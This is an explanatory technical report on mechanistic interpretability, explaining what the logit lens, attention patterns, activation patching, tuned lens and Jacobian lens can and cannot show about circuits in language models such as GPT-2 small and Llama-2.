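# Why the logit lens, attention patterns and activation patching do not add up to a complete circuit

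## What it means to claim that a circuit has been found

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers usually explain a behaviour by proposing a circuit, which is a set of the network's parts, and the connections between them, that is meant to account for how the network carries out that behaviour. They have proposed circuits for copying repeated text, comparing numbers and picking the right name in a sentence. In language models, they rely heavily on three tools. The logit lens decodes an intermediate state into words, attention patterns show which positions a part of the model takes information from, and activation patching replaces an internal state with one from elsewhere and measures the change in the output.

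The example throughout is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied prompts of this kind in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

### One prompt through the model

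GPT-2 small works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt has fourteen tokens: thirteen words and a comma. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

There are 12 layers, and each has two parts. The attention part consists of 12 heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position on its own, without access to the other positions. If h is the residual stream before a layer, and one ignores normalisation for the moment, the layer computes

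h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on. Unrolling this over all layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do, shows that the last vector equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything that the attention parts and MLPs have added. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: a layer can put information into some directions of the vector, and a much later layer can pick it up from there.

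A head's work splits into two separate operations. One pair of weight matrices (query and key) produces the attention pattern, the weights A(i, j) with which the head, at position i, mixes information from the positions j that it can see, meaning i itself and everything before it. Another pair (value and output) fixes what it takes from each of them. Written out, the head adds

Σ A(i, j) · W · x(j), summed over j,

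to the stream at position i, where x(j) is the stream at position j and W is the product of the output and value matrices. A head at the final "to" might put nearly all its weight on "Mary". That leaves open whether the vector it adds raises the score of "Mary", lowers it, or has nothing to do with names. (GPT-2 small has heads of the lowering kind, as Wang and colleagues found.)

After the last layer, only the vector at the final "to" matters for the next word. The model normalises this vector by subtracting the mean, rescaling to a standard size and applying a learned linear map. (The same kind of step comes before every attention part and every MLP.) The unembedding, the final matrix, then turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, the logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The rescaling slightly complicates the sum of component outputs because its factor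 depends on the whole vector, so a component that adds a lot shrinks the share of all the others. For a fixed input, the factor is the same for every component, and Barez and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting it aside. However, replacing a state in the middle of the run can change the factor.

The usual measure of success on this prompt is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong answer:

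logit(Mary) − logit(John) = (u(Mary) − u(John)) · x

Here x is the final vector after normalisation, and u(Mary) and u(John) are the two names' vectors in the unembedding. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. Over 100,000 prompts of this type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name against the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts, but its mean probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The gap between 99.3% and 79.7% presumably comes from prompts on which "Mary" has a higher logit than "John" but a lower one than some third word. So a circuit that accounts for the logit difference accounts for the choice between two names, but the measure mostly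 leaves out why the model expects a name there at all.

### Nodes, edges and grain

A circuit is a subgraph of the graph of a model's whole computation. The nodes of the full graph are the steps of the computation, and an edge means that the output of one step enters another. The full graph is very dense because every component takes as input a sum of everything earlier, which gives nearly every earlier component an edge to every later one.

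Definitions of a circuit differ. For Wang and colleagues, it is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an overview of the field, defines it as the minimal subgraph responsible for a task, which suggests that there is exactly one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, and they point out that the result then depends on the method. By that definition, two teams with different thresholds can publish different circuits for the same behaviour without either making a mistake.

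Researchers also choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. If each attention layer and each MLP is one node, GPT-2 small has 24 of them. Splitting attention into heads gives 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The MLPs can be split further into about 37,000 single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so a list of neurons is often hard to interpret. Some researchers therefore use learned features instead. These are patterns of activation, usually directions in the model's internal space, that a separately trained model picks out and that often correspond to something nameable. But the separately trained model only approximates the original, and Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit built from its features may cover only part of the real mechanism.

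Researchers also have to choose whether to separate nodes by token position. Wang and colleagues treat a head at the final "to" and the same head at the second "John" as separate nodes, while Bayat Makou and colleagues do not separate positions. At any level of detail, the inside of each node remains unexplained. For example, a diagram of heads with one box labeled "MLP" leaves out how the MLP works, even if every arrow is correct.

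### Three claims under one word

The weakest claim to have found part of a circuit is that a component matters, meaning that the behaviour changes when the component is removed or its output is replaced. Little follows from such a test, whether or not the behaviour changes. When Wang and colleagues removed the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did the task well, except when they removed the one in the first layer. When they removed all the later MLPs together, the model could no longer do the task, so the small effect of removing each one alone did not show that the group was unimportant. The first MLP evidently matters, but the experiment doesn't show what it does.

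A stronger claim is that a set of components is enough to produce the behaviour. To test it, a researcher keeps the set, overwrites everything else with uninformative values, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of attention heads for the running prompt, but they left the MLPs, the normalisation and the embeddings intact when testing it, so they tested only whether those heads are enough given working MLPs.

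Sufficiency also does not single out one circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran an automatic circuit search on five Pythia models doing a plain copying task (after A B C D … A B C, predict D), using separate inputs for rare words, common words and the frequency bands in between. They got 75 circuits. The wiring differed from band to band, but connections found only with rare words also helped on common ones, and in every model except the smallest, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. They conclude that the search draws from a class of interchangeable subgraphs. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests did detect two mechanisms in those models. This gives some weight to their failure to find separate mechanisms in Pythia, at least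 for this task and for circuits drawn between whole components.

The strongest claim is that a circuit shows which algorithm the network uses and how the weights carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) divide such an explanation into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (its place in the network), and ask whether the standard tests determine either one uniquely. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every subgraph, and 85 subgraphs computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label its neurons as logic gates consistently with the neurons' actual values. They also wrote down two different algorithms for XOR and, for each, found places in the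 network where intervening on neurons had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicts.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments, larger networks admitted many more explanations, but networks that had to learn several functions at once admitted fewer, up to about four functions. Language models are large and also learn many functions, so the two results point in opposite directions for them. A pragmatic reply is that rival explanations do no harm if each of them predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. That seems right as long as the explanations agree on the inputs people care about, which they do not in the next example.

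### Two algorithms that look the same through all three tools

Each of the three tools establishes less than a claim about an algorithm requires. The logit lens shows which words a state resembles when it is decoded as if it were the final state. An attention pattern shows which positions a head draws on. Patching shows how the output changes when one particular state is replaced with another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence using a ladder from the theory of causation, whose rungs are association, intervention, and counterfactuals about a single case. The lens and the attention pattern are observations, so they support claims of association. Patching is an intervention. They argue that interventions on a circuit can show that this change to these components altered behaviour on these prompts, but do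 not yet show that the behaviour has a unique location.

Now suppose that a model solves the running prompt with three heads. A matching head at the second "John" attends to the first "John". A relay head at the final "to" attends to the second "John" and brings a signal to the final position. A copying head, also at the final "to", looks at the names in the opening clause, skips whatever the signal rules out, and copies the remaining name to the output. There are two things that the signal could be:

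- Under the name rule it means "skip John".
- Under the place rule it means "skip the fourth token", whatever stands there.

Suppose also that the signal sits in directions the unembedding hardly reads. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves room for such directions. Under both rules, the logit lens at the final position then shows "Mary" after the copying head has run, and the attention patterns are the same. The patching experiment replaces the relay head's output with its output on a sentence with three different names, where nobody is mentioned twice. The copying head then receives no signal and divides its attention between Mary and John, so the logit difference falls to about zero, again under both rules. All three observations are correct, but they do not distinguish the two algorithms.

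The two rules can disagree on ordinary text, even though both fit Wang and colleagues' description of the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the one that is left. In "When Mary and John left John's house, John gave a drink to", the name rule skips both early Johns, while the place rule skips only one and leaves the other available for copying. Anyone who wants to predict where the model fails needs to know which rule it uses, even if the two are counted as implementations of one algorithm.

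Telling the two rules apart takes a patch designed with both in mind. Wang and colleagues ran such patches on the heads in GPT-2 small that correspond to the relay, replacing the heads' output with their output on altered versions of each prompt. The table shows these altered versions as variants of the running prompt, with the toy rules' predictions and, in the last column, the average that Wang and colleagues measured.

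| Relay output comes from | Name rule predicts | Place rule predicts | Measured logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the prompt itself | Mary | Mary | 3.55 |
| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave …" | John | John | −3.16 |
| "When John and Mary …, John gave …" | Mary | John | −0.99 |
| "When Anna and Paul …, Paul gave …" | no preference | Mary | 2.45 |

Swapping only the giver, as in the second row, is a natural first experiment, but its huge effect does not distinguish between the rules. The last two rows do, and they indicate a mixture of the rules. The logit difference is roughly 2.31 times the place signal plus 0.99 times the name signal. Each signal counts as +1 if it is intact and −1 if it points to the wrong person, and the name signal counts as 0 if it refers to somebody who is not in the sentence. The mean error of this formula is 7% of the unpatched value.

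Even so, Wang and colleagues say they do not fully know what the two signals are. Longer text before the names left the result unchanged (3.56 before patching, 3.57 after), so the place signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of John rather than a fixed position such as "fourth token". They also lacked the time to check whether the weights of the matching heads implement a detector of repeated tokens, so that claim remains a conjecture. The evidence for the algorithm in those heads comes from attention patterns and patching.

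## Decoding intermediate layers with the logit lens

The residual stream has the same width after every layer, so a researcher can apply the unembedding to it at any point in the model. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced this technique on GPT-2 and called it the logit lens.

To apply the logit lens, a researcher runs the model on a text and stores the residual stream at every position after every layer. The researcher then applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to each stored vector, and writes the top-scoring token into a grid with one row per layer and one column per position. In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the early rows often contain nonsense, later rows contain words of roughly the right kind, and the predictions then improve. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token at one layer is "oreceptor", and at a later layer it is the correct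 "oregressive". The grid leaves out most of the distribution, so nostalgebraist also tracked how highly each layer's reading ranks the model's final answer. By the middle layers, the readings had usually narrowed to far fewer likely tokens, even where the order of the leading ones was still wrong.

According to the post, the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". In one of its examples, the input text says what people sometimes mean by "plasma", then repeats the phrase "when people say" in a second sentence. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" as the next word, but the lens ranks the word low at that position until the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information somewhere to copy the word, but the lens gave no sign of it for most of the layers.

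A basic check is to apply the lens to the last layer, where it must reproduce the model's real output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that forbid a word, reports running this check on every prompt. The check catches mistakes such as normalising twice, but it can't validate a reading from any earlier layer.

### What the lens sets to zero

Write h(ℓ) for the stream after layer ℓ, F(k) for everything that layer k adds to it, L for the last layer and U for the unembedding. Then the model's output is

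logits = U · norm(h(ℓ) + F(ℓ+1) + … + F(L))

This is exact for every ℓ, because it only regroups the sum from the previous section. The logit lens computes

lens(ℓ) = U · norm(h(ℓ))

which is the same expression with all the later updates set to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out. Zero is a fairly arbitrary stand-in for what the later layers add. It does little harm if those layers make small changes, or if they mainly strengthen whatever is already ahead.

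The logit lens assumes that intermediate states are in the format the output layer expects, which Barez and colleagues call a critical limitation. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist imagines a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates its input in some arbitrary way. No information would be lost, but the unembedding would produce nonsense at the intermediate layers. Two features of transformers make this less likely. Each layer computes x + f(x), so leaving a coordinate alone is easy, while moving everything to new coordinates takes learned weights. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. These tendencies don't guarantee that layer 5 and layer 40 use the same coordinates.

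A toy model shows two ways this assumption can fail. Its residual stream has two coordinates and no normalisation, and its vocabulary has two tokens. Token A's score is the first coordinate and token B's is the second. At some intermediate layer the state is (2, 1), which the lens decodes to A. Suppose first that a later layer adds (−3, 1) on every input. The final state is then (−1, 2) and the model outputs B, so the lens was wrong. Because the shift is the same on every input, adding (−3, 1) to the intermediate state before decoding corrects the lens for all of them.

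Now swap that layer for one that turns the state a quarter-turn anticlockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). (It can still be a residual layer. It adds (−x−y, x−y).)

| Intermediate state | Lens reading | Answer if the later layer adds (−3, 1) | Answer if the later layer rotates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | A | B, from (−1, 2) | B, from (−1, 2) |
| (−2, −1) | B | B, from (−5, 0) | A, from (1, −2) |

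With the rotation, the lens is wrong about both states, and in opposite directions. Suppose one tries to fix this by giving B a constant head start c. The state (2, 1) needs c to be above 1, and the state (−2, −1) needs it to be below −1, so no constant works. The repair has to be a matrix, here the same quarter-turn. (Tuned and Jacobian lenses, which come next in this report, both apply a matrix before decoding.)

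### Bias and drift in trained models

To measure the constant kind of error, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a body of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. They then compared the two averages using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This test is lenient because a lens could be wrong on every prompt and still pass if its errors cancelled out.

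In the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. This means that the lens assigned the tokens the model tends to produce roughly 1/16 to 1/32 of the probability they should have had. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure, although Pythia 12B is about 75 times larger.

A bias like this is easy to mistake for a finding about the model. If the lens generally underrates names at early layers, part of the layer-to-layer rise of "Mary" on the running prompt would appear on any prompt, including those where the answer is "John". That part would not be evidence that the model is building support for "Mary". Belrose and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the direction of the bias could profit by betting against the early readings, which wouldn't be possible against a rational agent's beliefs.

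Other failures are more visible. In two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading is often the input token itself in more than half the layers. On the running prompt, that would mean reading "to" at the final "to". In GPT-2, nostalgebraist had found that early readings almost never resemble the input, so the same procedure extracts different things from different models. On a sample passage, the lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. This was so even with a version that nostalgebraist had devised for this family of models, which sends the state through the last transformer layer before decoding it.

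There is also evidence of the error that adding a constant can't correct. Belrose and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia 12B by their covariance, which measures how much the coordinates of the residual stream vary and which vary together. Two coordinates with very high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. When they are excluded, the covariance changes gradually, and layers further apart are less similar. The final layer often differs sharply from those before it. Because training fitted the unembedding to the final layer, these differences give reason to expect the logit lens to misread earlier layers, though they don't show which readings are wrong.

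GPT-2's final normalisation ends by adding a learned vector b, so every lens reading contains another constant, U · b, whatever the state, as the blog post *LogitLens without bias (GPT2)* explains. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that this term largely encodes how common each word is. When they removed b from GPT-2 small, the divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest versions of GPT-2 it rose only to 0.17, so the problem mostly affects the smaller models, which circuit researchers often use. A GPT-2 small state with no information about the next word would presumably decode to a list of common words.

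*LogitLens without bias (GPT2)* recommends dropping the bias term b when studying what a state represents. That seems right, but without b the last layer no longer reproduces the model's output, so one has to run the basic check before dropping it. The plots in the 2020 post leave out b because they show states from before the learned part of the normalisation. Two published grids for the same model can therefore differ only because one includes b and the other doesn't.

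Some researchers respond by using only the layers where the readings look sensible. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose a script, restricts the lens to the last ten layers, where fragments of romanised words are legible. This avoids the worst layers, but a legible reading can still be wrong, as "A" was in the toy model.

### Decoding single components

Because the final state is a sum and the unembedding is linear, one can also decode each component's contribution separately. This is direct logit attribution. If a head adds the vector c at the final "to" of the running prompt, its contribution to the logit difference is

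(u(Mary) − u(John)) · c / s

where s is the factor by which the final normalisation divides on this prompt. (One can fold the rest of the normalisation into the u vectors, except for b, which belongs to no component.) Together with the starting vector and b, the contributions of all heads and MLPs add up to the model's logit difference. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides a head's contribution further, by the position that it came from. A head's output is already a weighted sum over positions, so each position j contributes

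A(i, j) · (u(Mary) − u(John)) · W · x(j) / s

The sign for "Mary" then shows which of the two names gains from what the head copies there.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses the method on a model that places digits in a grid. When a digit is already in a column, one head lowers that digit's score in every cell of the column and slightly raises it in the neighbouring columns. The study reports ablations of its specialised heads alongside the attributions, which is good practice because an attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output. The relay head in the previous section's toy circuit writes in directions that the unembedding hardly reads, so its attribution would be near zero even though the circuit fails without it.

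A large attribution can mislead too. The method assumes that whatever a component writes into the stream stays there until the end, and Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which this is false. They studied GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers, and measured how much of each head's output is still present in the stream later on. If b is what a head wrote and a is the stream at some later point, the measure is

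a · b / |b|²

Janiak and colleagues measured how much of an attention head's output remains later in the model, where 1 means it is fully present and 0 means it is gone. For head 2 in the first layer, the measure stays near 1 until the third layer's attention heads have run, then falls to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer write in the opposite direction, and together they typically remove about 91% of the early head's output. To test whether this removal depends on the early head's output or is a coincidence, Janiak and colleagues removed that output from what the third-layer heads copy. The measure then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the early head's output.

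Attribution credits the early head for its output and counts the erasure of that output under the later heads. Over random samples of training text, the two attributions correlated at −0.70. To show how this could mislead, Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts whose correct answers happen to lie along the early head's output. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", and the model correctly prefers "bottom" to "top". Attribution credits the head with helping. But when they fed the head unrelated text instead, 300 times, its attributed contribution hardly changed, so it gets this credit whatever the prompt is about. Four other heads with high attributions on these prompts lost them when fed unrelated text, as expected of heads that use the context.

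Janiak and colleagues advise averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a component that always raises the logit for "bottom" no longer appears to help find the correct answer. They also advise testing components by activation patching. Their results show that a large attribution isn't enough reason to include a head in a circuit, but they cover only one head in one small model, so they don't show how common erasure is.

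### English in the middle layers

One dispute about multilingual models depends on how far to trust logit lens readings. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. They chose words whose Chinese and English translations are each a single token, so that they could read the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English counterpart at each layer.

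In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the logit lens gives neither word noticeable probability in the first 40. The English word "flower" dominates from about layer 41 to layer 70, even though the task contains no English. The Chinese word takes over only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold a concept that isn't a word in any language, rather than an English word that the model then translates. They suggest that this concept lies closer to the English token because the model saw so much English. They also measured how closely a state lines up with the token vectors of the unembedding, relative to how closely those vectors line up with each other. This figure stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%, just as the Chinese word replaced "flower" in the lens output. So while the lens gave "flower" a high probability, much of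 the state lay in directions that barely affect any token's score.

The English may be an artifact of the lens. A constant bias favours the same words on every prompt, so it can't produce "flower" unless the state carries something about flowers. But it could make the English word more probable than its equivalent in another language, and the English claim rests entirely on that difference. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) decoded intermediate states in several ways and found that the raw logit lens assigns more probability to English than a tuned lens does, while the tuned lens favours the languages of the task. This isn't decisive either, because training pushes a tuned lens towards the model's final output, which is in the target language. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because it would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. But a further estimate,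 based on the representations themselves, also favours the task's languages, which makes the raw lens's result look less secure.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend the stronger claim that models make their key decisions in a space centred on English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the lens readings. In Mandarin, this happened for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English. The English equivalent often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama-3.1 it rarely appeared for words such as prepositions and articles.

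They also tried to change the topic of a sentence by adding a vector to the model's internal state, and vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from text in the sentence's own language. This evidence, at least, comes from an intervention, but we would expect the same result if the model used shared concepts that lie near English, or if it represented topics more cleanly in the language it knows best.

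Other experiments copy whole states from one run into another. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran Llama-2 7B on two translation prompts, "book" from German to Italian and "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. What the model answered depended on the layer:

- From layer 0 to 11, it still gave the Chinese word for "lemon".
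- From layer 12 to 16, it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon".
- After that, it gave "libro", the Italian word for "book".

So at this position the output language arrives before the concept, and one can change the language without changing the concept. They also averaged the representation of a concept over several source languages and had the model translate the average. Translation improved, which is hard to explain if the representation is tied to its source language. (A model that had already turned every source word into the same English-like state would presumably pass this test too.)

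Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used longer texts and three newer models. They took passages that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last-token state from the good run into the bad one. In Gemma 3 4B, copying at layer 16 switched much of the output to English, whether the state came from the same passage or an unrelated one. From layer 17, the source passage mattered, so the state carried the content by then. In a reading-comprehension test, copying the state for the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while states from other questions left it near chance. Target languages other than English were mostly settled later, at layers 22 to 24. Applying the logit lens without any copying gave a matching map of these layers.

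Qian and Scherrer describe the early stage as an English default, but the good runs behind that result were translations into English, so English was already the requested language at their last tokens. The copying directly shows only the layer at which such a request takes effect. The order of the stages is better supported, because it recurs in all three models, though less sharply in Llama-3.1 8B, and fits what Dumas and colleagues found for single words. It may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall in which the concept came before the language.

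On balance, the copying experiments support the view that a model represents content in a form it can combine with different output languages. The results don't require the model to form an English word along the way. The states may well lie closer to English tokens than to those of other languages, but the raw lens can't reliably measure how much closer.

### What can be decoded and what is used

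Even a perfectly calibrated lens reading would miss information that later layers use. For example, the toy model's stream could have a third coordinate that doesn't directly affect either token's score, and a later layer could add this coordinate to the second one. The lens would then decode both (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) to A, with the same scores, but the model would answer A from the first state and B from the second, by 6 to 2. In a real model, the coordinates that the lens misses include those that heads use to find the right position and those that MLPs use for intermediate results. Wendler and colleagues note that all of this enters a lens analysis only as noise.

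The layer at which logit lens readings diverge may not be the layer at which the model makes its decision. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the probability of the forbidden word stays near zero through layer 21 of a 28-layer model, whether or not the model goes on to obey the instruction. The curves for the two outcomes separate only in the last layers, which is taken to suggest that the instruction takes effect, or fails to, in those layers. That may be right, but the readings would look the same if the model had made the decision ten layers earlier, in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output, and only later begun to convert the result into word predictions.

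The opposite error is to assume that the model uses whatever we can decode. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite the top token decoded at layer 10. The same problem affects probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as the language of a text, from a model's states. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) stresses that a successful probe shows only that the information is present.

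Qian and Scherrer describe a case in which a model's state seems to contain information that the model doesn't use. At layers 24 and 25 of Gemma 3 4B, a small set of learned features captures 91% to 95% of the average difference between the last-token states for closely related target languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. But copying the whole state from a run that writes one language into a run that writes the other changed the output language in only 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% without copying. The choice of language may depend on other positions or on several layers together, and the experiment doesn't show which.

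## Corrected lenses and what they still leave out

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues learns from data both of the repairs that the toy model needed, a constant and a matrix.

### The tuned lens

Where the logit lens puts zero for the later layers' updates, the tuned lens puts a learned constant b(ℓ), one vector for each layer, because a model may rely on the average of those updates. It also multiplies the state by a learned matrix A(ℓ), which translates from the coordinates of layer ℓ to those the unembedding expects:

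tuned(ℓ) = U · norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

Training starts from the plain logit lens and leaves the model and its unembedding fixed. The researchers run the model on ordinary text, compare the lens's distribution over next tokens with the model's final distribution, and adjust A and b to reduce the KL divergence between the two. They don't use the word that actually comes next in the text. If the model makes a mistake, a well-trained lens predicts the same mistake, so learning facts that the model doesn't know would not reduce the divergence. Training every layer's lens takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

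The tuned lens predicts text better than the logit lens in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tried. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also removes most of the logit lens's bias towards particular words. A lens trained on one layer usually works on neighbouring layers too, though somewhat less well. One trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

A lens could achieve all this by relying on features that the model does not use. To test for that, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the coordinate along it to its average. They then removed the same directions from the model's own states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had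 a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

They also checked whether the lens's reading and the model's answer change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text and compared the two changes. The changes matched better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

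These tests largely rule out a lens that relies on irrelevant information, but they reveal little about when the model works out the answer. If a state contains a clue to the answer, the lens may convert it into the answer in one step, while the model needs ten more layers. Removing the clue changes both outputs, so the tests don't expose this difference.

### Answers that appear too early

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it can show an answer before the model has computed it. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" but nothing yet about the number. In the training text, states like this one often come before "8", so the matrix A can learn to map one to the other. The lens then outputs "8", although so far only the lens has made the step from spider to 8.

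Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. On a prompt that leads to "red" by way of Mars, the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while their own lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". "Mars" appears in the tuned lens at some layers, but ranks below predictions of the output. They also found that the matrix A does almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, where nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant b, which is the same on every prompt.

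If a tuned lens shows "Mary" at an early layer of the running prompt, the state contains information that predicts "Mary", but the model may not have picked a name yet. For some uses, this distinction doesn't matter. Belrose and colleagues flagged prompts with injected instructions by checking only whether the sequence of lens readings looked unusual.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a matrix that nobody trains to predict anything. Imagine nudging the state at layer ℓ and position t very slightly and watching how the final layer's states move, at that position and at later ones. For tiny nudges the response is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Its entry (i, k) is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes with coordinate k of the earlier one. The Jacobian lens averages this matrix over many texts:

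J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

jacobian(ℓ) = U · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ))

The corrected lens multiplies the residual stream state by J, an averaged Jacobian, before the unembedding. If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the average runs over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Jacobians are averaged because one from a single prompt mixes what a direction means in general with its effect in that one context, a reason *U-Space* (2026) also gives. Each word has its own direction in the residual stream. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes a word's score as the dot product of the state with that direction, divided by a factor that all words share.

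The toy model shows how the corrections differ. Its state is (2, 1), and the lens has to predict how a later layer will change it.

| Later layer | Model's answer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds (−3, 1) on every input | B | A | B | A |
| Rotates the state by a quarter-turn | B | A | B | B |

Adding a constant doesn't change how the output responds to small changes, so the Jacobian lens leaves constants out. This alone makes the lens a worse predictor of the output, but it may also make it a better guide to what is specific to a prompt. The lens also picks up the hidden third coordinate from the end of the last section, decoding (2, 1, 0) to A and (2, 1, 5) to B, as the model does.

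Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens correlational and their own lens causal. The difference is real but partly one of degree. If the states followed a Gaussian distribution and the final state depended on nothing else, the average Jacobian would equal the matrix that best predicts the final state by least squares. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) works out how nonlinear layers and non-Gaussian states make the two matrices differ.

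Comparing published readings also requires checking how the lens was built. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the reference code sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them, and that the code skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, whose states are atypical. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise. *REVEAL* (2026) adds that the final normalisation depends on the context, so averaging the effect on states differs from averaging the effect on logits. A Jacobian lens score therefore only loosely represents the average effect on a word.

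### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked how high each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them, including the two-step factual questions, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, as expected of a lens that reports the next token.

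Gurnee and colleagues then intervened on the model by removing the direction for the intermediate concept in the two-step questions. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either older lens. When they swapped the "spider" and "ant" coordinates in the prompt about legs, the answer changed from "8" to "6". Over 50 such questions with randomly chosen replacement concepts, swaps produced the answer matching the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps using the older lenses' directions succeeded substantially less often.

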